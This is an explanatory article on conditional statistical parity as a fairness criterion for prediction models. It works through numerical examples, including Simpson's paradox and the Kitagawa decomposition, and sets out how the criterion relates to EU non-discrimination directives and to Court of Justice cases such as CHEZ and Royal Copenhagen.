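# Conditional statistical parity and EU non-discrimination law: when legitimate factors justify different risk estimates for different groups

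## What are conditional parity and EU non-discrimination law?

Conditional statistical parity is a fairness criterion for models used to decide who gets something. A model meets it if, among people who are alike in certain factors accepted as legitimate reasons for different results, such as illness or income, it selects members of every group at the same rate. EU non-discrimination law is the body of treaty articles, directives and court judgments that forbids employers, landlords, insurers, hospitals and others to disadvantage people on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin and age. The criterion comes from computer science, so it may not fit the law.

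In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) stated that conditional statistical parity aligns with EU non-discrimination law. They called it especially relevant where comorbidities (other illnesses that a patient has at the same time) or biological differences justify different risk estimates for different groups. They wrote that alignment "could be desirable from a legal perspective", but did not claim that a model which passes the test is lawful, though a hospital could easily read the paper that way. They also did not address the important question of which part of the law the criterion matches.

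The study by Matos and colleagues is a scoping review, which maps a literature without pooling its results. The team searched five databases for English-language work from January 2014 to October 2024, screened 820 records and kept 19 reports. They found 23 more through citations. From these 42 papers they extracted 63 fairness metrics, only 19 of which researchers had originally defined for health care. The team left "bias", "parity" and "disparity" out of the search terms because their meanings vary between fields, so a paper that used "parity" but not "fairness" could enter only through the citations. They also excluded causal definitions of fairness that require predicting what would have happened to the same person in another group.

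The team then graded the metrics as recommended under a stated condition, usable with caution, or inadvisable. Conditional statistical parity is one of only three to receive the top grade. The appraisal was qualitative, without simulations or patient data, and its legal point rests on a 2021 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, *Why fairness cannot be automated*. Russell is also an author of the review, which is no reason to doubt the claim but means that the review adds no independent support for it. The team was more cautious about US law. They warned that the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, is neither necessary nor sufficient as a test of disparate impact under US law. A metric can differ from the legal doctrine in Europe too.

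Matos and colleagues caution that practice remains inconsistent when the protected characteristic has more than two values, as ethnic origin does, and when analysts must condition on several categorical factors at once. Neither situation is unusual in medicine. For example, conditioning on five illnesses, each present or absent, creates 32 kinds of patient to compare.

### Risk estimates, thresholds and parity

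A risk estimate is the probability a model gives that a person has, or will have, some outcome. Diagnostic models estimate whether a patient has a disease now, and prognostic models estimate whether an event such as a heart attack will follow within a set period. To turn an estimate into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the probability above which the clinic acts. American guidelines on cardiovascular disease, which Matos and colleagues cite, define intermediate risk as starting at 7.5% and high risk at 20%. With the threshold at 7.5%, the clinic flags a patient whose estimate is 8% but not one whose estimate is 7%.

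A protected characteristic, written A below, is a ground on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. Data scientists often use the looser term "sensitive attribute". The review's glossary, for example, includes socioeconomic status, which no EU equality directive protects.

Statistical parity means that the rate of a decision is the same in every group. If D = 1 stands for a positive decision (the clinic flags the patient, the bank grants the loan), then for every group a:

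P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1)

Conditional statistical parity requires the same equality separately among people who are alike in the legitimate factors, written L. These are the variables that someone has accepted as good reasons for a different result. For every value l of those factors and every group a:

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a) = P(D = 1 | L = l)

People who share the same values of L form a stratum. Both formulas restate definitions from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), which was written with American bail decisions in mind. In the paper's example of the conditional version, courts detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates. The paper rightly puts "legitimate" in quotation marks, because the mathematics doesn't determine which factors belong in L. A person has to choose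 them, and a legal dispute may well be entirely about that choice.

Either condition can apply to the risk estimate instead of the decision. It then requires the same distribution of estimates in each group, or in each group within a stratum. Matos and colleagues classify conditional statistical parity as a measure of decisions. The choice of threshold therefore matters, because equal decision rates at a threshold of 7.5% do not guarantee equal rates at 20%.

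Neither formula contains the true outcome, so the review places both criteria among its 15 "performance-independent" metrics. The other 48 compare how well a model performs in each group. Leaving out the outcome is useful when the records may be unreliable. The standard example is an American model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate their needs. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the model underestimated how ill they were. Matos and colleagues think a performance-independent metric might have exposed the problem earlier. However, if a disease really is more common in one group, even a perfectly accurate model can fail statistical parity. Conditioning on L is meant to account for such differences.

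Prostate biopsy illustrates the proposed use of conditional statistical parity. Doctors may refer men for biopsy when their level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, is 3 ng/mL or more, and prediction models help to identify those at high risk of serious cancer. If a model recommends biopsy more often in one subpopulation than in another, known risk factors should account for the gap. If they do not, the model's developers may have missed a risk factor, or the way they gathered their data may have skewed the sample. When the criterion is used this way, failing it is a reason to investigate further but does not establish that anyone has discriminated.

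Under the second formula, risk estimates can be "group-specific" only on average. A model may flag more men than women overall, because more men have the illnesses in L, but it must flag men and women with the same illnesses at the same rate. Matos and colleagues recommend this criterion only if there is "no expected interaction" between the legitimate factor and the protected characteristic. An interaction exists when the same factor changes the risk by a different amount in each group. If diabetes raised the risk of a heart attack more in women than in men, equal flagging rates among diabetics would leave some high-risk women unflagged. Many biological differences presumably involve such interactions, so they are an awkward example of where the criterion is especially relevant.

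### Which grounds the law protects, and where

Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights sits at the top of EU non-discrimination law. It prohibits discrimination on a long, open-ended list of grounds, including sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, genetic features, language and property. The Charter binds EU institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. Directives, which are EU laws that each member state must turn into national law, therefore matter more in most everyday disputes.

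Four EU non-discrimination directives are central here. Directive 2000/43, the Racial Equality Directive, covers racial or ethnic origin. Directive 2000/78, the Employment Equality Directive, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Directive 2004/113 covers equal treatment of women and men in goods and services, and Directive 2006/54 covers their equal treatment at work.

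| Ground | Work and vocational training | Healthcare | Education | Goods and services, including credit, insurance and housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes (2000/43) | Yes (2000/43) | Yes (2000/43) | Yes (2000/43) |
| Sex | Yes (2006/54) | Partly (2004/113) | No, apart from vocational training | Yes (2004/113) |
| Age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation | Yes (2000/78) | No | No, apart from vocational training | No |

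The Racial Equality Directive clearly covers discrimination based on ethnic origin in healthcare. The directive applies to social protection, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), a five-yearly account of how the two directives of 2000 work in practice, explicitly lists healthcare as part of that field.

For sex, the law is less explicit, because Directive 2004/113 does not list healthcare separately. The directive covers services open to the public, and medical care falls under it as a service, which in EU law means something normally provided for payment. In free movement cases, the Court of Justice has treated hospital care as a service even when a sickness fund pays. Under the directive's preamble, differences in care that result from physical differences between men and women do not count as discrimination, because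 men and women are then not in comparable situations.

No equality directive covers healthcare for the remaining grounds. A hospital that uses a model to pass over older patients does not breach Directive 2000/78, although an employer who screened staff with the same model might. National law may well protect the patient, but it varies. The European Parliament's research service found that the level of protection differs by ground both within and across the EU (EPRS, 2025). ILGA-Europe's *Equality betrayed* calls the result a "hierarchy of protection". This matters for the Lancet claim because age is a standard input to clinical prediction models, and there is no directive on age in healthcare with which a fairness criterion could align.

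The horizontal equal treatment directive, proposed in 2008 to close the gap, would protect people on all four of these grounds outside work, in health, education, housing and other goods and services. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that it would "fill a major gap". However, Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU requires the member states to agree unanimously, and they have never done so on this directive.

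In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. It later reversed that decision, and the proposal was not on the list of withdrawals of 6 October 2025, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU. In a letter to ministers, the Commission said it had kept the proposal because the European Parliament and a large majority of member states supported it, and named the directive as a priority for 2026. The directive has made little progress since. When employment and social affairs ministers met on 29 June 2026, it came up only under "other business", where the Cypriot presidency reported on its status, according to the Council of the EU's *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council (Social policy)* (2026). Ireland, which took over the presidency for the second half of the year, made reaching an agreement one of its aims,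 according to EPR's *Irish Presidency to Promote Employment of Persons with Disabilities*.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Within their fields, the directives forbid two main forms of discrimination. The first, direct discrimination, occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It is lawful only under exceptions in the legislation itself.

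Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The rule is still lawful if it is objectively justified, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The legitimate factors in conditional parity do not correspond to any single part of these definitions. A shared illness might help show that two patients are in a comparable situation, or it might help justify a rule that disadvantages one group. Courts treat comparability and justification as separate steps.

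The European Commission concluded in its July 2026 report that both directives of 2000 apply to discrimination by algorithm. According to the report, a system discriminates directly if it uses a protected characteristic itself to treat people worse in comparable situations, while using a proxy, such as a postcode that carries information about ethnic origin, can be indirect discrimination. The Commission admits that real systems can be hard to classify as one or the other, and there are few decisions to go by. Among the member states, only the Netherlands reported cases that a court or an equality body had dealt with, and there was almost no technical testing of algorithms for discrimination to report.

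## What does conditioning change in a parity test?

Conditioning changes which people a parity test compares. Statistical parity compares whole groups, while conditional statistical parity compares only people in those groups who have the same legitimate factors. A model can pass either test and fail the other.

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to flag patients for a heart clinic. It checks the model on 1,000 patients from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. Half of group A has high comorbidity, compared with a fifth of group B. The model flags 60% of high-comorbidity patients and 10% of low-comorbidity patients in each group.

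| Comorbidity | Group A: patients | Group A: flagged | Group B: patients | Group B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 300 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Low | 500 | 50 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 350 (35%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

The model fails statistical parity by 15 percentage points but satisfies conditional parity exactly when comorbidity is the legitimate factor L. The whole gap arises because a larger share of group A's patients are in the stratum that the model flags often.

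To close the gap by flagging more of group B's low-comorbidity patients, the hospital would have to flag about 29% of them, compared with 10% of similar patients in group A. That is a poor remedy if clinic places should go to the sickest, but if the hospital wants both groups to use the clinic equally, passing the conditional test is not enough.

A group's overall rate is the average of its stratum rates, weighted by the share of the group in each stratum:

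P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(L = l | A = a) × P(D = 1 | L = l, A = a)

The sum runs over all values l of the legitimate factors, and A stands for the protected characteristic. Conditional parity makes the last term equal across groups but does not constrain the shares. If the shares are also equal, plain parity holds. For example, if half of group B also had high comorbidity, the model would flag 35% of both groups.

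### Splitting a gap into two parts

Suppose the model flags only 50% of group B's high-comorbidity patients and everything else stays the same. It flags 180 patients in group B, or 18%, so the overall gap grows to 17 points and conditional parity fails as well. The hospital will want to know how much of the 17 points comes from the difference in illness and how much from the model flagging equally ill patients at different rates.

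The American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this kind of problem in 1955. She wanted to compare death rates in populations with different age structures, but the arithmetic works for any rate. Let p_A be the share of group A in a given stratum and r_A the rate at which the model flags those patients, with p_B and r_B for group B. Each stratum contributes p_A r_A − p_B r_B to the overall gap. A difference between two products always splits as follows, which the reader can check by multiplying out:

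p_A r_A − p_B r_B = (p_A − p_B)(r_A + r_B)/2 + (r_A − r_B)(p_A + p_B)/2

Adding up over the strata gives the Kitagawa decomposition:

Gap = Σ (p_A − p_B)(r_A + r_B)/2 + Σ (r_A − r_B)(p_A + p_B)/2

The composition part, on the left, measures the effect of the groups' different comorbidity. The treatment part, on the right, measures the effect of different flagging rates among patients with the same comorbidity. For the hospital:

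- Composition: (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.55 + (0.5 − 0.8) × 0.10 = 0.135
- Treatment: (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.35 + (0.1 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.035

So 13.5 of the 17 points come from different comorbidity and 3.5 from different treatment.

This split is exact, but others are possible. Kitagawa's formula weights the 10-point shortfall in the high stratum by the average of the two groups' shares, which is 35%. An analyst would attribute 5 points to treatment using group A's share, but only 2 using group B's. The average is a sensible compromise, but it is a convention, so each side in a dispute could pick the weights that suit it.

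A treatment part of zero does not establish conditional parity either, because differences in opposite directions can cancel. If the model also flagged 15.4% of group B's low-comorbidity patients instead of 10%, the treatment part would be zero, but the model would still fail to flag some of group B's sickest patients. An auditor therefore needs the rates in each stratum as well as the total. "Treatment" here means only a difference that comorbidity does not account for. Smoking might account for it, if the hospital accepted smoking as another legitimate factor.

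To restore conditional parity, the hospital could lower the decision threshold for group B's high-comorbidity patients until it flagged 60% of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the most useful rule satisfying conditional parity sets a separate threshold for each group in each stratum. However, such a rule uses ethnic origin directly in the decision, which creates a separate legal problem.

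### Equal totals, unequal strata

Conditioning can also expose a difference that plain parity misses. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* with an invented bank that approves loans for 50% of men and 50% of women.

| Income | Share of male applicants | Men approved | Share of female applicants | Women approved |
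|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

At every level of income, the bank's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for women than for men. The overall approval rates match only because the women who apply have higher incomes. In Kitagawa's terms, the difference in composition raises women's overall approval rate by 20 points relative to men's, and the difference in treatment lowers it by the same amount. If applicants with the same income are equally creditworthy, the bank appears to discriminate against women, and a regulator who looked only at the overall rates would miss it.

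The hospital's original model passes only the conditional test and the bank passes only the plain one, so neither criterion implies the other. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, describe the two as generally incomparable. Conditional parity can excuse a gap that plain parity would not, but it is the stricter test in the loan example.

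Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears within several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The best-known case comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants for the autumn of 1973. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell reported in *Science* in 1975 that the gap did not persist within departments.

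| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

In four of the six departments, women had the higher admission rate. But departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and just over half of the men applied there, compared with only 7% of the women. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

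Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, removed the effect of department choice by giving men and women the same mix of departments as all 4,526 applicants combined. The average admission rate was then 39% for men and 43% for women. Across the whole university, Bickel and his colleagues found a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women".

Berkeley's admissions still did not satisfy conditional parity. In Department A, women's admission rate was 20 percentage points higher than men's, and the study found a significant bias against women in four of the university's 85 departments and against men in six. Admission rates also can't show whether department is a fair factor to condition on, because that depends on why women applied where they did and why those departments had so few places.

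### Explainable and illegal discrimination

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they began to train models on records of past decisions that might be discriminatory. Early methods forced equal acceptance rates on whole groups. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, objected that this overshoots when the groups differ in some relevant way, and that it then discriminates in reverse. In the American census data they used, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. A model that assigned both sexes the same average income would pay men less for the same hours. (The men in these data earned almost three times as much for about 16% more hours, so hours can presumably explain only a small part of the gap.)

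They therefore split the total gap into an explainable part and a remainder that they called "bad" discrimination:

D_all = D_expl + D_bad

Their example is an invented university with 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. Eight in ten women apply to medicine, and eight in ten men apply to computer science, which is easier to get into. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, while computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, the university accepts 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 percentage points.

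The explainable part depends on the acceptance rate each programme would have had without bias. Žliobaitė and colleagues used the midpoint of the male and female rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would accept 24% of women and 36% of men, so choice of programme explains 12 points of the gap and the other 10 are bad discrimination. The explainable part is the same quantity as Kitagawa's composition part, but Žliobaitė and colleagues derived it from a theory of discrimination in which the decision-maker scores each candidate fairly, then adds a fixed bonus for men and deducts the same amount for women. If men and women in each programme are equally able, the unbiased rate lies roughly halfway between the two observed rates.

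They considered using each programme's actual overall rate instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Programme choice would then explain 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 as bad discrimination. They rightly rejected this option because it would transfer the bias from sex to programme. Medicine's overall rate is low partly because the university is biased against women and most applicants to medicine are women. If 17% were treated as the proper rate, a model trained on the result would penalise everyone who applied to medicine.

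Their method, local massaging, corrects the historical records before anyone trains a model on them. Within each programme, it ranks applicants by their estimated chance of acceptance and relabels those closest to the cut-off until both sexes reach the midpoint rate. In medicine, it would relabel 40 rejected women as accepted and 10 accepted men as rejected. Corbett-Davies and colleagues summarise a version that keeps each stratum's overall rate unchanged. A related method, local preferential sampling, keeps the labels but deletes some records near the cut-off and duplicates others.

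Žliobaitė and colleagues tried both methods on a sample of 15,696 people from the American data. Removing the sex column before training did not remove the bad discrimination, because other columns carried the same information. The older, global methods overshot, especially with marital status as the explanatory factor. The local methods brought bad discrimination close to zero in nearly every case. They worked less well on 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, where sex was only weakly related to the other columns. Accuracy fell by 5% at most, but it was measured against the original, discriminatory records, so some of that drop does not mean the predictions got worse.

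The method makes two strong assumptions. Someone from outside, a legislator or an expert, has to name the explanatory factor, and the past discrimination must have been direct, with no bias already working through that factor. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on demographic targets for generative AI, repeats the warning that conditioning variables can encode historical unfairness, in which case the method would count some discrimination as explained. The choice of factor matters greatly in practice. In the American data, a "relationship" column with values such as "husband" and "wife" explained much of the income gap between the sexes because it nearly restates a person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues left it to lawyers to decide whether that explanation is acceptable.

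*Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013), a longer article, allows for more than one explanatory factor and replaces "bad" with "illegal" as the label for the difference those factors leave unexplained. "Illegal" is too strong, because this difference is a statistical quantity and a court would still have to decide whether the law forbids it.

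### Limiting cases

What conditional parity requires depends so heavily on L that certain choices turn it into a different criterion, or into none.

If L has the same value for everyone, the test conditions on no factors. All patients belong to one stratum, and L = l drops out of the formula because it is true of each of them. This leaves P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1), which is plain statistical parity. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, notes that for CVs, too, the conditional measure equals the plain one when the stratum is the entire database.

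**All inputs as factors.** Let X be all the model's inputs, and suppose that X does not include A. The risk estimate is then a function f(X). If the hospital sets L = X, all patients in a stratum have the same inputs and therefore the same estimate, f(x), whatever their group. The model flags all of them or none, so the rates are equal across groups and the model passes. If the model also has a random element, it still passes as long as that element does not depend on the group.

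Any model that ignores A can pass in this way, even if one of its inputs is a close proxy for A. Ritov and colleagues give the example of American car insurers, who have for decades charged higher premiums in mostly minority neighbourhoods. If postcode is one of the factors in L, conditional parity permits this practice, and Ritov and colleagues call enforcing the criterion "vacuous" here. The same proof works for a model that uses only some of the factors in L. Ghassemi and colleagues mention this as one way to achieve conditional parity, but warn that a model restricted to the legitimate factors may predict too poorly to be useful.

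**The true outcome as the factor.** Let Y = 1 if a patient goes on to have a heart attack and Y = 0 if not. Setting L = Y gives:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y)

For y = 1, the model must flag the same share of future heart-attack patients in each group. For y = 0, it must wrongly flag the same share of patients in each group who will not have a heart attack. Together these conditions are equalised odds, a criterion that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016. A perfect model always satisfies it, because D = Y means that D is the same for everyone with the same Y, whatever their group.

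Conditioning on comorbidity does not have the same effect. The hospital's original model passes conditional parity. Suppose that in both groups, 40% of high-comorbidity patients and 5% of low-comorbidity patients will have a heart attack, and that the model flags 90% of these future heart-attack patients in the high stratum but only 48% in the low stratum. To match the flagging rates in the first table, it must also flag 40% of the other patients in the high stratum and 8% of those in the low stratum. Overall, it then flags 85% of the future heart-attack patients in group A and 76% in group B, because a third of group B's heart attacks occur in the low stratum, compared with a ninth of group A's. Among patients who will not have a heart attack, it wrongly flags 20% in group A and 12% in group B. The model therefore fails both conditions of equalised odds, although it treats patients with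 the same comorbidity level alike.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) classes conditional statistical parity under "independence", which concerns only the model's decisions, and equalised odds under "separation", which also involves the true outcome.

**Factors that determine the group.** Suppose all of group A's patients attend one clinic and all of group B's attend another, and the hospital includes the clinic in L. No stratum then contains members of both groups. The formal definition by Ghassemi and colleagues covers only values of L that occur in both groups, so every model satisfies it here, even one that flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Few real datasets are so extreme, but a long list of factors can have much the same effect by leaving many strata with members of only one group.

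### Averages, distributions and decisions

The hospital could compare the risk estimates themselves instead of the decisions. Within each stratum, it might require the groups to have the same average estimate or the same full distribution of estimates. These requirements differ from each other and from equal flagging rates at a single threshold. The table shows invented estimates for high-comorbidity patients only, with two possible models for group B. It uses the 7.5% and 20% thresholds from the American heart guidelines.

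| High-comorbidity patients | Risk estimates | Average | Flagged at 7.5% | Flagged at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% for six in ten, 5% for the rest | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Group B, model 1 | 8% for everyone | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| Group B, model 2 | 25% for six in ten, 5% for the rest | 17% | 60% | 60% |

Under model 1, the groups have equal averages, but at the lower threshold the clinic flags all of group B and only 60% of group A. Under model 2, the clinic flags both groups at the same rate with a 7.5% threshold but at very different rates with a 20% threshold.

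The three versions are related in a simple way. Write S for the risk estimate. The share of a group that the clinic flags at threshold t is P(S ≥ t), and two distributions are identical exactly when these shares agree at every t. Equal distributions therefore mean equal decisions at all possible thresholds. For an estimate between 0 and 1, the average is also the sum of these shares over all thresholds:

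E(S) = ∫ P(S ≥ t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The gap between the two groups' averages is therefore the sum of the gaps in their flagging rates across all thresholds, and gaps in opposite directions offset each other. With model 1, group B's flagging rate is 40 percentage points higher at thresholds between 5% and 8%, and 60 points lower between 8% and 10%. Since 40 × 3 = 60 × 2, the averages are equal.

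Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, found the same problem in trained models. They trained a neural network to predict employment from American census data while giving men and women the same average score. The averages became almost equal, but the distributions still differed visibly. They proposed measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves instead, which is zero only if the distributions coincide. When they re-examined existing "fair" models with such measures, the conflict between fairness and accuracy was stronger than earlier results had suggested. Their work concerns plain parity, but the same reasoning applies within each stratum.

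Ritov and colleagues point out that equal distributions have a practical advantage, because if the estimates satisfy conditional parity, so does anything computed from them alone. A hospital whose doctors choose their own thresholds would need this version, provided that no doctor sets a different threshold for each group. Equal distributions are also harder to achieve. Ghassemi and colleagues measure the distance between the two distributions in each stratum and combine the distances into one figure. The auditor has to choose how to weight the strata, much as in the Kitagawa decomposition.

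Authors use the name "conditional demographic parity" for more than one of these requirements. In insurance, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) defines it as equal average premiums among customers who share the permitted risk factors, whereas the strict form in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) requires the entire distribution of prices to be equal. The 2026 paper adds that the usual regression test assumes the average gap is the same at every level of the risk factors. That assumption fails for the hospital's altered model, which flags group B 10 points less often in the high stratum and equally often in the low one. An ordinary linear regression on the 2,000 patients, with group and comorbidity as variables, would give a single gap of about 3.2 points.

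## How does EU law decide whether a group difference is discrimination?

A gap between groups, such as the bank's male and female applicants, does not by itself break EU law. A court must first identify the measure that produces the gap, decide which people are in comparable situations, and find less favourable treatment or a particular disadvantage. If the evidence raises a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the defendant, who must rebut the presumption or, where the law allows, justify the measure.

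National courts carry out this test. When they are unsure what a directive means, they can ask the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets the law but leaves the final decision to them. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) set out the elements of a case for computer scientists, but warn in the subtitle that the law "is not a decision tree". Judges sometimes take the test's questions in a different order, and the same fact can matter to more than one question.

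### The measure and the people compared

The measure can be a written rule, a selection criterion or an unwritten practice. With a prediction model, a claimant might challenge the whole system, a single input or the decision threshold. This choice determines what the defendant later has to justify.

*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015) concerned an electricity company's practice of placing meters higher in a mainly Roma district than elsewhere. In 1999 and 2000, CHEZ mounted the meters in that district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's own property. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, could not read her meter and believed the company was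 overcharging her. She was not Roma, but the Court held that the Racial Equality Directive covers anyone who suffers the same treatment alongside the group that a measure targets or mainly affects.

Direct discrimination requires a comparison with someone in a comparable situation. The Court of Justice said that judges must assess comparability in light of all the elements that characterise the situations. It then found that, in principle, all customers of the same electricity distributor within an urban area are in a comparable situation when it comes to having a meter they can read, whatever their district.

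According to Cox (2015), who represented Nikolova before the Court, the company wanted to compare the district only with others where people tampered with meters to a similar extent. This was in effect a request for a conditional comparison, with the district's level of tampering as the legitimate factor L. Under that comparison, the difference in treatment would have disappeared if the company had put meters on pylons in every district with a lot of tampering. The Court refused to narrow the comparison, but it let the company raise tampering again as a justification.

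The phrase "comparable situation" appears in the directive's definition of direct discrimination but not in its definition of indirect discrimination. In *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, a report for the European Commission, Tobler (2022) lists what a claimant must establish and puts a question mark after comparability. Equal pay law has its own comparability requirement, since it compares men and women who do the same work or work of equal value.

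### Direct or indirect?

Under the CHEZ ruling, a measure can discriminate directly even if its wording never mentions the protected characteristic. If the company introduced or kept the high meters for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents, that was direct discrimination, even though non-Roma residents also had high meters and Roma customers in other districts did not. For direct discrimination, ethnic origin must have determined the decision, but it need not have been the only reason.

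The Court pointed the Bulgarian judges to several pieces of evidence. The company used the practice only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In other cases it had asserted that most of the people who damaged meters and made illegal connections were Roma, which suggested it was relying on stereotypes. It had produced no evidence of the damage, saying that everyone knew about it. It had imposed the high meters on every resident for many years, whether or not anyone had tampered with that person's meter.

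If the judges still did not find an ethnic reason, the practice would count as indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. The company's stated criterion, a location where many people had tampered with meters, did not refer to ethnicity but affected mainly Roma residents. Bulgarian authorities had classified such cases inconsistently. The anti-discrimination commission first found indirect discrimination in Nikolova's case. After a court annulled that decision, the commission found direct discrimination on a different ground. In similar cases, the Supreme Administrative Court had found no discrimination of either kind.

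A measure can also be directly discriminatory because its criterion is inseparable from a protected characteristic. The standard example is pregnancy, which the Court treats as inseparable from sex. By contrast, Weerts and colleagues explain that a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits was only indirect discrimination against women, because it excludes many men and admits some women. Tobler distinguishes the cases about inseparable criteria from those in which the Court examines the reasons for a measure. McCrudden, in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, asks whether the Court had rethought direct and indirect discrimination altogether.

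Whether a lender that uses postcode in its model discriminates directly or indirectly could depend on why postcode is there. If the lender chose it because of the ethnic groups living in each area, the discrimination looks direct. If an algorithm selected it only because it predicted default, the discrimination seems more likely to be indirect, although a lender that knew of the ethnic pattern and kept the variable might have trouble persuading a court of that. The claimant does not have to prove hostility in either case.

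The classification matters because it determines which defences are available. The Racial Equality Directive has two exceptions to its ban on direct discrimination: genuine and determining occupational requirements, and positive action by member states against disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. The directives on sex and age have other exceptions. Unless an exception applies, a defendant cannot justify direct discrimination by arguing that the characteristic predicts risk well or that ignoring it would be expensive.

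This difference makes sense because, in direct discrimination, the protected characteristic is itself the reason for the treatment, and the legislature has already decided when that is acceptable. An open defence would let every employer or lender reopen that decision with its own figures. In indirect discrimination, the treatment has some other reason, and almost any rule affects one group more than another. For example, a hospital that requires surgeons to have a certain qualification may exclude more people of one ethnic origin. Nobody could list every such rule in advance and decide which are acceptable, so the defendant may give its reason and the court then tests it. Weerts and colleagues add that the distinction determines how decision-makers, potential victims and society share the burdens of inequality.

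### What counts as a particular disadvantage?

Indirect discrimination requires a "particular disadvantage". In CHEZ, the Court of Justice told a Bulgarian court that this means the measure disadvantages people of a given ethnic origin in particular. The disadvantage need not be especially serious or obvious. The Court also held that Bulgarian law could not require damage to a legal right or a "legitimate interest". It relied on these passages again in P.M. v S. Snc, decided on 11 September 2025.

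A claimant can prove the disadvantage without statistics. There were no population figures for the district in Dupnitsa, but nobody disputed that the company put meters on pylons only in mainly Roma districts, and the Court accepted this as enough to show a particular disadvantage. In most cases about models, the claimant will need statistics, because people outside the company seldom know how its model treats others.

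Royal Copenhagen (*Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri*, 1995) dealt with which groups to compare. A Danish union complained that a porcelain maker paid its blue-pattern painters, nearly all women, less on average than the men who operated its automatic machines. Both groups did piece-work, so their pay depended partly on output. Another group of painters, also women, earned more than the men. The Court held that under a piece-work scheme a difference in average pay is not enough to establish discrimination, because the difference may only reflect how much each person produces.

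The Court also set conditions for a valid comparison. Each group must include all the workers who can be considered to be in a comparable situation, given factors such as the nature of their work, their training and their working conditions. The groups must also be large enough to rule out chance, short-term effects and differences in individual output. Neither side may assemble them arbitrarily so that one is mostly female and the other mostly male. Work, training and working conditions play much the same role here as the legitimate factors in conditional parity, and a court considers them before the employer has to justify any difference.

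In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court considered, among other questions, how large the gap must be. In 1985 the British government had required employees to complete two years with an employer before they could claim unfair dismissal. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez, whose employers dismissed them after about 15 months, argued that fewer women than men could meet this condition. The Court told the British judges to check whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet it. A smaller gap could also suffice if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period.

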